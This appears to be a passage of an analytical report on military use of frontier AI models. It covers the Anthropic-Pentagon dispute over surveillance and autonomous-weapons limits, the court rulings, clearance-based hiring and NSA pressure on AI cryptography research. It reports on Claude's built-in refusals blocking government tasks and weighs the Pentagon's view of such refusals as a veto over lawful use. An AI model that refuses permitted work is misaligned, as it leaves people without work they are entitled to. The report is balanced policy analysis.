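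Anthropic would accept the clause only with two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack without a human taking part in the decision. Its policy for military users had always contained both exceptions. The policy otherwise allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Claude could apparently help staff find and rank targets as long as people decided whether to strike, and the reported targeting work in Iran took place while both exceptions were in force. Such exceptions are therefore some evidence that a developer's model does not control weapons, but hardly any evidence that it is not used for targeting.

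### How a limit takes effect

Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude on a classified network, so it would have to learn of a breach of contract from a partner or the press before it could complain or end the agreement.

The refusals trained into a model work without anyone monitoring its use, but they are crude. A model comparing two lists of phone numbers can't distinguish tracing a foreign spy ring from watching a protest movement. According to the court, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude on prompts that mimic real tasks, so they can reject a version that refuses too often.

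Monitoring software can catch patterns that no single request would reveal, such as thousands of similar searches about Americans. For Claude Gov, the government or its contractors hold the logs, so they decide what to do about any such patterns. Engineers on site may also notice misuse, but only in the offices where they work, and secrecy rules could stop them from telling their employer.

The contract's wording can weaken the technical safeguards too. thezvi, who supports Anthropic and relies partly on private sources, reported that both sides expected deliberate refusals of lawful requests to breach an any-lawful-use clause. OpenAI apparently thought it could deliver whatever safeguards it chose and that the Pentagon would respect them. The Intercept uncovered a Pentagon request to OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", which suggests that officials saw refusals as an obstacle.

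### From renegotiation to blacklisting

In the fall 2025 talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. From early December to early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael traded emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and might collect more information about Americans than the user intended if used for surveillance. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

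Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which implied that Claude was a danger to the military. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions, which implied that Claude was indispensable.

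Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks that evening, having started negotiations only on Wednesday.

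A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems and from its contractors' defense work. Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment on Monday, 2 March, after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal decision a day later. In the assessment, Michael called Anthropic "hostile" and warned that the company might disable Claude during a war. Yet on the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here". The email makes it hard to believe that he seriously feared sabotage by Anthropic.

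### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI published part of its contract, and on 2 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments. The table compares those terms with Anthropic's position, as described in the court record and thezvi's account of the talks.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes, subject to operational requirements and safety protocols |
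| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare; objected to human oversight "as appropriate" | The model won't independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance; objected to analyzing large amounts of third-party and public data | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information; as amended, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
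| Intelligence agencies | Late in the talks, open to some work under the foreign surveillance law | As amended, no use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, according to Altman |
| Location | Thought a cloud-only rule made no difference | Any use for weapons must run in the cloud, not on the device |

OpenAI's clause on weapons adds little to existing rules. It applies only where law or policy already requires human control, and the standard in the main Pentagon directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment", leaves room for highly autonomous systems. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive. OpenAI said the contract locks in the rules as they stood at signing, but almost all the legal opinions that thezvi reviewed rejected that view. The contract cites the directive by date, though, so it may lock in that one document.

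Lawyers disagree more about the surveillance terms. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the amended language would go beyond current law by limiting the use of purchased data, if both sides applied it in good faith. But he also described how an unscrupulous Pentagon lawyer could get around it. The contract cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which defines surveillance as intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that searching purchased location records is not surveillance. The lawyer could also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply something continuous, which might allow a single query for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York.

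The amendment's express mention of commercially acquired personal information weakens the loophole Carson describes, because those words would have almost no effect if surveillance never included purchased data. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a contract without effect. But a court would have to hear the case first, and on a classified network OpenAI might never learn that anyone had queried such data.

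The two companies' terms differ most in who decides hard cases. Anthropic wanted limits even on lawful uses, while OpenAI mostly accepted the Pentagon's description of what the law already forbids and relied on its own safeguards for the rest.

### Opposite rulings under two laws

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and a designation under one of them can be challenged only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued both there and in San Francisco, and got opposite results.

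In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin held that this refers to covert acts, not an open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael had written it instead while he was negotiating the contract.

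On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, applying a 2018 law that covers attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system in order to deny or disrupt its operation. The ruling depended heavily on the meaning of "manipulate" and "deny", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. The majority read "manipulate" as skillfully operating or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, so a supplier could be a risk without any bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

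The two courts also saw the facts differently. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin discussed only the commercial version's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

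Lin's ruling struck down the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Reuters reported, but the designation remains in force and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties filed a brief in support, which warned that the panel's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent reported. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and no settlement appears to be public. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

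### A veto or a right to refuse

The Pentagon argues that a supplier must not hold a veto over lawful operations. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing a drone attack can't wait for the company's answer, though Anthropic may have meant the arrangement as flexibility. The D.C. Circuit's majority took the worry seriously, citing the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on. A democratic argument also supports the Pentagon's position, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI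 company.

Anthropic argues that a seller may decline uses it considers unsafe or wrong, especially when it knows how its product fails. The company stated its limits openly, had no means of switching Claude off and offered to help its customer leave. One weakness in its position is that "mass surveillance" has no standard definition in American law, so Anthropic would have had considerable discretion over what its limits covered.

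The Pentagon's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a poor reason to forbid every defense contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed that order.

### What the fight reveals about military use

The intensity of the dispute suggests that the Pentagon needs Claude. According to the D.C. Circuit's April 2026 order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024. News reports cited by Lin indicate that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model around that April, weeks after the designation. Central Command's reported use of Claude in Iran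 after the ban is stronger evidence of need than Hegseth's threat to compel supply, which could have been a bluff.

None of this establishes that the Pentagon wanted Claude for the two excluded uses. In February its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon could easily have issued that denial whether or not it was true, so the talks may be more informative. thezvi thought the two sides had probably found acceptable wording on weapons and reported that, at the end, the Pentagon was still insisting on analysis of large amounts of data about Americans. If that is right, the dispute is better evidence of interest in domestic data than in autonomous weapons.

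The dispute may also have been about authority. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, and the Pentagon first pressed Anthropic to drop its limits in talks about a portal where staff fill out travel forms. Since the Pentagon demanded the same freedom for office software, it was probably defending a principle. If every new contract has to include the clause, its presence is almost useless as a sign of targeting, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

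Politics probably explains much of the severity of the government's response. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and his ban covered agencies with no role in war. In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, called the label "plain old bullying". The D.C. Circuit's finding that the Pentagon acted over a contract term counts against this reading. But that term can explain only why the Pentagon ended the relationship, not why it tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers.

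OpenAI's amendment could help distinguish between these explanations. If it bars the use of purchased data to watch Americans, the Pentagon gave OpenAI within days much of what it had reportedly denied Anthropic, and a need to use data that way can't explain its break with Anthropic. If the loophole Carson describes exists, the Pentagon gave up very little and may have wanted the data all along. Comparing the last draft the Pentagon offered Anthropic with the text OpenAI signed would be a good test, because similar limits in both would suggest the dispute was about authority or politics.

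Later events could also help clarify the Pentagon's motive. If Anthropic accepted the clause and the Pentagon still excluded it, a dispute over terms would no longer fully explain the exclusion. Government lawyers have already argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract says, and Lin took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have protected the company. If the Pentagon began testing a more compliant developer's model for autonomous weapons, that would be much better evidence that it had wanted models for weapon control from the start.

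Congress may make future disputes easier to interpret. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defense bill in July contained language that would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. Under such a law, if a company refused to allow a use the Pentagon wanted, the Pentagon would have to find another supplier. The work it ordered from that supplier would show its intentions more clearly than any punishment of the first company.

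## Security clearances and staff moving between developers and the state

A developer that takes on classified work needs staff with security clearances, and it often has to advertise for them in public. Its job adverts can therefore reveal plans that are kept secret in its contracts. Such an advert for an engineer is often better evidence of military use than the hiring of a famous recruit such as a retired general, though famous recruits get most of the news coverage.

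### How a person gets a clearance

A security clearance is the government's decision that someone may see classified information up to the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. Many intelligence jobs require "TS/SCI", a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, which the government restricts to small groups, usually to protect its sources.

People can't apply for a security clearance on their own and need a federal agency or an approved contractor to sponsor them, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*. According to *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, a contractor must first determine that the access is essential to work under a classified contract, and can sponsor a recruit only after the recruit has accepted a job offer in writing. The candidate, usually an American citizen, fills in a long questionnaire. The Defense Counterintelligence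 and Security Agency (DCSA) then investigates, and officials weigh the results against 13 guidelines, according to Bureauify's *Security Clearance Guide for Government Contractors*. A cleared person may see only the classified information the job requires.

Getting a clearance takes months. ClearanceJobs (2026) reported that contractors' staff waited 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret early in fiscal year 2026, counting only the fastest 90% of cases. DCSA has since begun reporting an average for all cases, which is 243 days for Top Secret according to ClearanceJobs. The investigation takes 97 of those days and the decision afterward 126. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, an official progress report, gives a much lower figure of 57 days, but that figure covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest cases.

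OpenAI signed its amendment for classified networks on 27 February 2026. If it had sponsored an engineer for a Top Secret clearance that day, the engineer would have been cleared on 28 October, assuming an average wait. A developer that needs cleared staff sooner therefore has to recruit people who already have clearances, mostly from the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors.

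### How a company gets a clearance

A company needs a facility clearance, which is separate from its employees' personal clearances, to access classified information. Its key managers must get personal clearances as part of the process, according to DCSA slides in AUECO's *How to become a cleared facility* (2022). A chief executive's clearance may therefore show only that the company has a facility clearance.

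Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* explains that a company can't apply for itself either. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, so a frontier developer's sponsor could be the Pentagon or an integrator such as Palantir. DCSA receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. It publishes no processing time, but Cooley GO, a law firm's website, estimates three to six months, plus six months to a year if the company has to limit foreign owners' influence. Anthropic waited 18 months, the top of that range.

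A facility clearance lasts only while the company has an active classified contract. If a developer keeps one for years, it is almost certainly doing classified work. A new clearance is less conclusive, because U.S. Department of Defense guidance allows sponsorship before any contract is awarded if a company must see classified information to prepare its bid, and the company may not win the contract.

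A clearance shows that someone planned classified work, but not what the work was. A developer might need cleared staff to support a targeting cell, or to test whether its public chatbot reveals nuclear secrets. Clearances would be even harder to interpret if the National Security Agency (NSA) succeeded in requiring them for cryptography research, since many of those researchers would never work with a military unit.

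### What job adverts give away

Job adverts that require a security clearance can appear long before a developer's classified work becomes public. By March 2025, Taro's *Forward Deployed Security Engineer, Public Sector* listed an OpenAI job that required an active clearance and work at customers' sites. This was three months before OpenAI's first award from the Pentagon's CDAO and eleven months before its agreement for classified networks. A reader could have inferred that OpenAI expected classified work, but not that the Pentagon would be the customer, because Microsoft was already offering GPT-4 to intelligence agencies.

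An employer that requires an active clearance probably expects the work to start soon, since an employer that can wait eight months for a clearance may accept anyone able to get one.

The duties listed in a job advert are even more useful evidence. Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead* requires a TS/SCI clearance that is active or lapsed within the past two years, but the job involves strategy, policy proposals and public debate, all of which a person could do even if no soldier used Claude. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* instead embeds engineers with government customers, where they lead complex deployments of models. A fuller copy of the advert shows that OpenAI requires an active TS/SCI clearance and that the engineers will work with defense and intelligence staff, among others.

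OpenAI has also advertised for a delivery lead to work with intelligence agencies inside their secure facilities, and Anthropic has advertised on the recruitment site Greenhouse for someone with a TS/SCI clearance and experience supporting national security customers. Another OpenAI advert is for a *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*. CPSO usually stands for contractor program security officer, the person responsible for protecting a special access program at a company. The advert suggests that OpenAI was preparing for such programs, which is consistent with the Pentagon's plan to deploy frontier models in them.

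### Four kinds of hire

People with defense backgrounds do very different jobs at AI companies, and a total that combines them is hard to interpret.

| Kind of hire | What it suggests | Why it might happen anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists and advisers | The developer wants access to officials | Export controls and regulation affect every developer |
| Security staff | The developer fears spies | Its models are worth stealing |
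| Forward-deployed engineers | Customers use the model, or soon will | The customers may be civilian agencies |
| Weapons or targeting specialists | Use close to force | Safety teams need experts to block dangerous requests |

Most of the well-known recruits are advisers. In August 2025 Anthropic formed a national security advisory council of eleven former senators and senior officials to help it find uses for its models in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis (Anthropic, 2025). *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired Dean Ball, the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a policy team. *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (Eastmoney, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, counts at least three former Trump officials who joined OpenAI during the year and at least two who joined Anthropic. One of them, Chris Liddell,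 a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February.

Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastmoney's source that the government can hurt or help these companies through procurement, supply chain designations and export controls, and that the companies have seen it is willing to. Her explanation would apply even if the military had no interest in the companies' models.

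The most senior of these recruits was Dan Driscoll, who resigned as secretary of the Army in September 2026 and joined OpenAI two months later. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who sees the hire as part of a trend of recruiting officials to win government business. OpenAI also expects Driscoll to help its teams understand the "operational needs" of national security institutions, which is closer to product design than to lobbying. But the company says he will focus on America's allies, and he may have limited influence in the current Pentagon after his reported clashes with Hegseth.

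Some people have moved the other way, though only part-time. In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer; and the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. An Army spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that they would advise on "broader conceptual things like talent management".

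A year later, the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credited the first group with influencing analysis of munitions supplies and strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technologies. This is advice about weapons, but it does not establish that any weapon runs an OpenAI model. By then Weil had left OpenAI, and none of the three officers in the second group came directly from a frontier developer.

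Hires from government into security jobs are easier to explain. OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security, and it has also recruited from the CIA. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that monitor its own employees, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. A company with that problem would want former counterintelligence officers regardless of who its customers were.

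Some hires may reflect either a developer's interest in defense work or its need for security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Rogelberg cites him as an example of OpenAI's growing interest in defense, while Constantin mentions him in describing how the company protects itself from spies. Both explanations are plausible, so an observer could not have learned much from his appointment about whether the military would use ChatGPT.

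Forward-deployed engineers are much stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to send expensive staff to a customer that isn't using its product or about to start. OpenAI's contract allows for such engineers at combatant commands. Its job adverts show that it was trying to hire people for this work, but they can't show where anyone it hired ended up.

The strongest evidence of military use would be hires whose skills are mainly useful for attacks, such as officers who developed target lists or engineers who built fire-control software. Hiring a former explosives expert would be more ambiguous, because developers also need to stop ordinary users from getting help with bombs. A job advert that asked for targeting experience and placed the recruit with a named military command would be very hard to explain as safety work.

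### Counting hires properly

A developer may recruit more people from defense simply because it is growing. In March 2026 OpenAI planned to expand from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026). To keep the share of staff with defense backgrounds the same, it would need about 78% more of them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

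Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 employees, 30 of whom have defense backgrounds, and nobody leaves over the next two years. The numbers are illustrative.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| People hired | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Hired from defense | 10 | 30 |
| Share of hires | 1% | 1% |
| Employees at year's end | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Employees from defense | 40 | 70 |
| Share of employees | 2% | 1.4% |

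The company was no more likely to hire people from defense than before, and their share of its staff fell from 2% to 1.4%. A headline could still truthfully report that hiring from defense had tripled.

A comparison group helps separate a change at AI developers from a change across the economy. Banks are a useful comparison for security staff and lobbyists, because they also face spies and regulators but don't sell language models to armies. Cloud companies are a better comparison for engineers, because they already have cleared staff who support government customers. If the share of hires from defense rose from 1% to 2% at cloud companies but stayed at 1% at an AI developer, the developer would be falling behind the trend.

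The share of hires can also hide a real change. If the ten recruits in the first year were lobbyists and the thirty in the second were engineers working at military commands, the evidence of use would be much stronger, even though the share stayed at 1%. Thirty engineers can do the same work at a command whether their employer has 2,000 employees or 5,000. The share is a good measure of whether the whole company is turning toward defense, but the number of engineers and where they work are better measures of use.

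The number of adverts can also differ from the number of jobs, because a company may post one advert for ten jobs or repost a job it can't fill. Monthly counts of distinct roles that require an active clearance, sorted by duties, would be more reliable than a list of famous names.

### The influence of a few people

Critics of the revolving door between government and industry could object that percentages don't measure influence, since one former Army secretary who knows how the service buys software might affect policy more than a hundred engineers. *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition* (Mecklin, 2026) maps links between two congressional committees and more than 100 defense contractors, consultants and lobbyists. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) argues that AI companies hire former officials to get what they want, from lax regulation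 to lucrative contracts.

The objection is right about influence, which remains a concern even if the share of defense hires falls. But a developer can use influence to win a contract for office software as easily as one for targeting, so influence is weak evidence of how the military uses a model.

It is also hard to tell when personal ties have made a difference. Weil became an Army officer in the same month that OpenAI received its $200 million agreement, but the agreement came from CDAO, not the Army, and the selection must have begun earlier. Anthropic's advisers could not prevent its break with the Pentagon, which came exactly six months after the company announced the council. The council may still have helped in ways outsiders can't see, or its members may have lacked useful contacts in the Trump administration.

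Driscoll's move offers a better test because he has close ties to one service, the Army. If the Army starts buying much more from OpenAI while the Navy and Air Force do not, his connections become a plausible cause. But if the Army also buys more from Google and xAI, the increase would more likely result from the policy he left behind than from his new job, because he pushed for commercial software as secretary.

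## Secrecy and travel limits on AI researchers

A security clearance normally lets a company's staff see government secrets. By December 2026 the NSA, the Pentagon's code-breaking agency, was reportedly considering requiring clearances for work on AI companies' own discoveries. In China, some AI researchers could reportedly no longer travel freely. Such restrictions can suggest a hidden weapons program, but a state may also impose them to keep its experts from emigrating or to fix a security flaw before criminals find it.

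Imposed secrecy means that a state orders or presses researchers to withhold something they would otherwise have shared. Frontier developers also keep many secrets without state pressure. In 2023, OpenAI published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened protection of its model weights under its own safety policy. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company would have kept quiet without a government request, because the company may present such a request as its own decision.

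### What American law allows

Classification, the best-known tool, is poorly suited to private research. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A theorem that an AI company proves with its own money and computers normally meets none of these conditions, though it could if the company did the work under a government contract. The main exception is information about nuclear weapon design, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it. Congress has passed no similar law for AI or cryptography.

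The government can impose an invention secrecy order on private work, but only if someone applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies, and if an agency objects to disclosure, the office withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to publish. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Inventors can claim compensation, and those who break the order risk two years in prison. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, received a secrecy order for a cipher device, but the government lifted the order after protests. A company that finds a flaw in someone else's encryption has no reason to apply for a patent, so secrecy orders would rarely apply to such findings.

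United States export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a colleague from abroad, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, and the company may need a license. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt, and so is fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. But research loses that exemption if the researchers accept limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A company that agrees to let an agency approve its papers could therefore bring its work under the export rules. The control list includes tools designed to defeat encryption, but it is less clear when a mathematical idea counts as technology for such a tool.

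Officials can also ask companies to adopt such limits voluntarily. A request needs no statute and leaves no public record, and a court has nothing to review if the company agrees. Companies that sell to the Pentagon, or whose unreleased models the government examines, have good reasons to agree. The NSA used this method in the early 1980s, when some American academics voluntarily sent it their cryptography papers before publication.

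### The pause on AI cryptography

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing new cryptographic attacks. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used the Mythos model to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and to attack a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

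The companies handled their next discoveries very differently. On 2 December the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

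Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The companies did not mention a pause in research in the statement.

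The reports of a pause in cryptography research come from anonymous sources. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had held back from possible breakthroughs in cryptography. Three days later, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop such research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, as summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). On 6 December, Reuters reported that Google had also been asked and described possible permanent rules, in a story republished by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). These rules would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, give the NSA a first look at significant code-breaking results, and limit what commercial users can do to find weaknesses.

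| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use | On the record, from the government and two companies |
| OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their findings | On the record, from both companies |
| The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | Anonymous sources, in several news outlets |
| Google's work came to a standstill in November | Two anonymous sources, in Reuters |
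| Anthropic's work has been on hold since October | One anonymous source, in Reuters |
| The NSA is considering clearances and a first look | Two anonymous sources, in Reuters |

The request is therefore well supported, but the extent of the pause is less certain. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Either the pause did not cover that work or Anthropic had finished it before the pause.

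The proposed rules are much less certain than the request. Reuters could not determine whether they would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Constantin (2026) notes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Enforcement would also be awkward, because a mathematician studying a public cipher doesn't need access to classified information, the usual condition for a clearance. The NSA would probably need a new legal basis, or contracts that made the research government work.

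OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports government control in this field. He said on a podcast that it was for the government to decide "who sees what when", and he called research into code-breaking a "huge national security issue". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security. Neither Altman nor Clayton confirmed the pause.

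### Can a state keep mathematics secret?

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Goldwasser (2026) similarly argues for continuing to test encryption in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. The joint statement cites her argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Castro (2026) adds in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding weaknesses could leave Americans, including their government, more exposed to attack.

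The history of cryptography supports these critics in the long run, but it also shows that secrets can last for years. A mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, invented the method now called RSA in 1973, and American academics found it independently in 1977. IBM researchers discovered a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Academics first published it in 1990.

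The government might need only a few years' delay. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027, and the details of the weaknesses will matter much less once everyone else has switched too. But AI may shorten such delays. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

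There is therefore a stronger case for withholding known attacks than for stopping the search for new ones. OpenAI would help thieves if it published an attack before banks had replaced their encryption, but if it stops looking, a weakness that a Chinese developer finds may come as a surprise. Intelligence officials reply that China could steal unpublished work from the companies. That is a good reason to guard the results more closely, but it justifies stopping the search only if the companies can't protect them.

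Keeping the discovery partly secret also gave away clues to what it was. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the NSA's guidance listed the encryption methods operators should remove, and within two days the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda had inferred from the list that the hidden discovery might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. An adversary's experts could make the same inference. The security expert Bruce Schneier said that a reliable source had told him one such curve was "broken", in the technical sense that cryptographers use.

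The proposed rules would be especially hard on foreign staff. American AI companies employ experts from many countries, and clearances usually go only to citizens. The companies would have to seek exemptions or limit the work to Americans. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research because it would be classified. Some of them could then leave for countries where they can continue their work, taking much of their knowledge with them.

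### Passports and exit limits in China

China has relied more on controlling AI researchers than on controlling what they publish. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage. Beijing believes the United States did this in 2018, when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou of Huawei at America's request. People who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterward.

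In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and could not travel abroad freely. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, reportedly held the passports. Officials were also reportedly screening investors who wanted to meet the company's leaders. Both news reports relied on anonymous sources, and neither established who had ordered employees to hand in their passports. High-Flyer could have acted alone to avoid losing staff to rivals, although the screening of investors makes official involvement more likely.

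Chinese employers collect passports from many people who do no weapons work. Civil servants and managers of state companies have long had to hand theirs in, and the Financial Times reported in 2024 that local authorities were extending the practice to schoolteachers. If officials hold teachers' passports to limit foreign influence, they may well hold the passports of the country's most admired AI engineers for the same reason. Holding DeepSeek engineers' passports is therefore weak evidence that the company works for the People's Liberation Army.

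A later case has an even clearer commercial explanation. Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese founders, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese government opened a review of the sale, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country during the review. Manus had built its product largely on other companies' models, including Claude, so the founders were unlikely to be hiding a military program based on a frontier model of their own. China more likely wanted to stop a company with Chinese roots from passing its technology and staff to an American buyer.

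An exit ban is stronger than travel advice. Chinese law lets the government stop citizens from leaving if it decides their departure may endanger "national security and interests". That phrase covers economic interests as well as military ones, so even a ban officially based on national security is weak evidence of what the person was working on.

### Fission and the crypto wars

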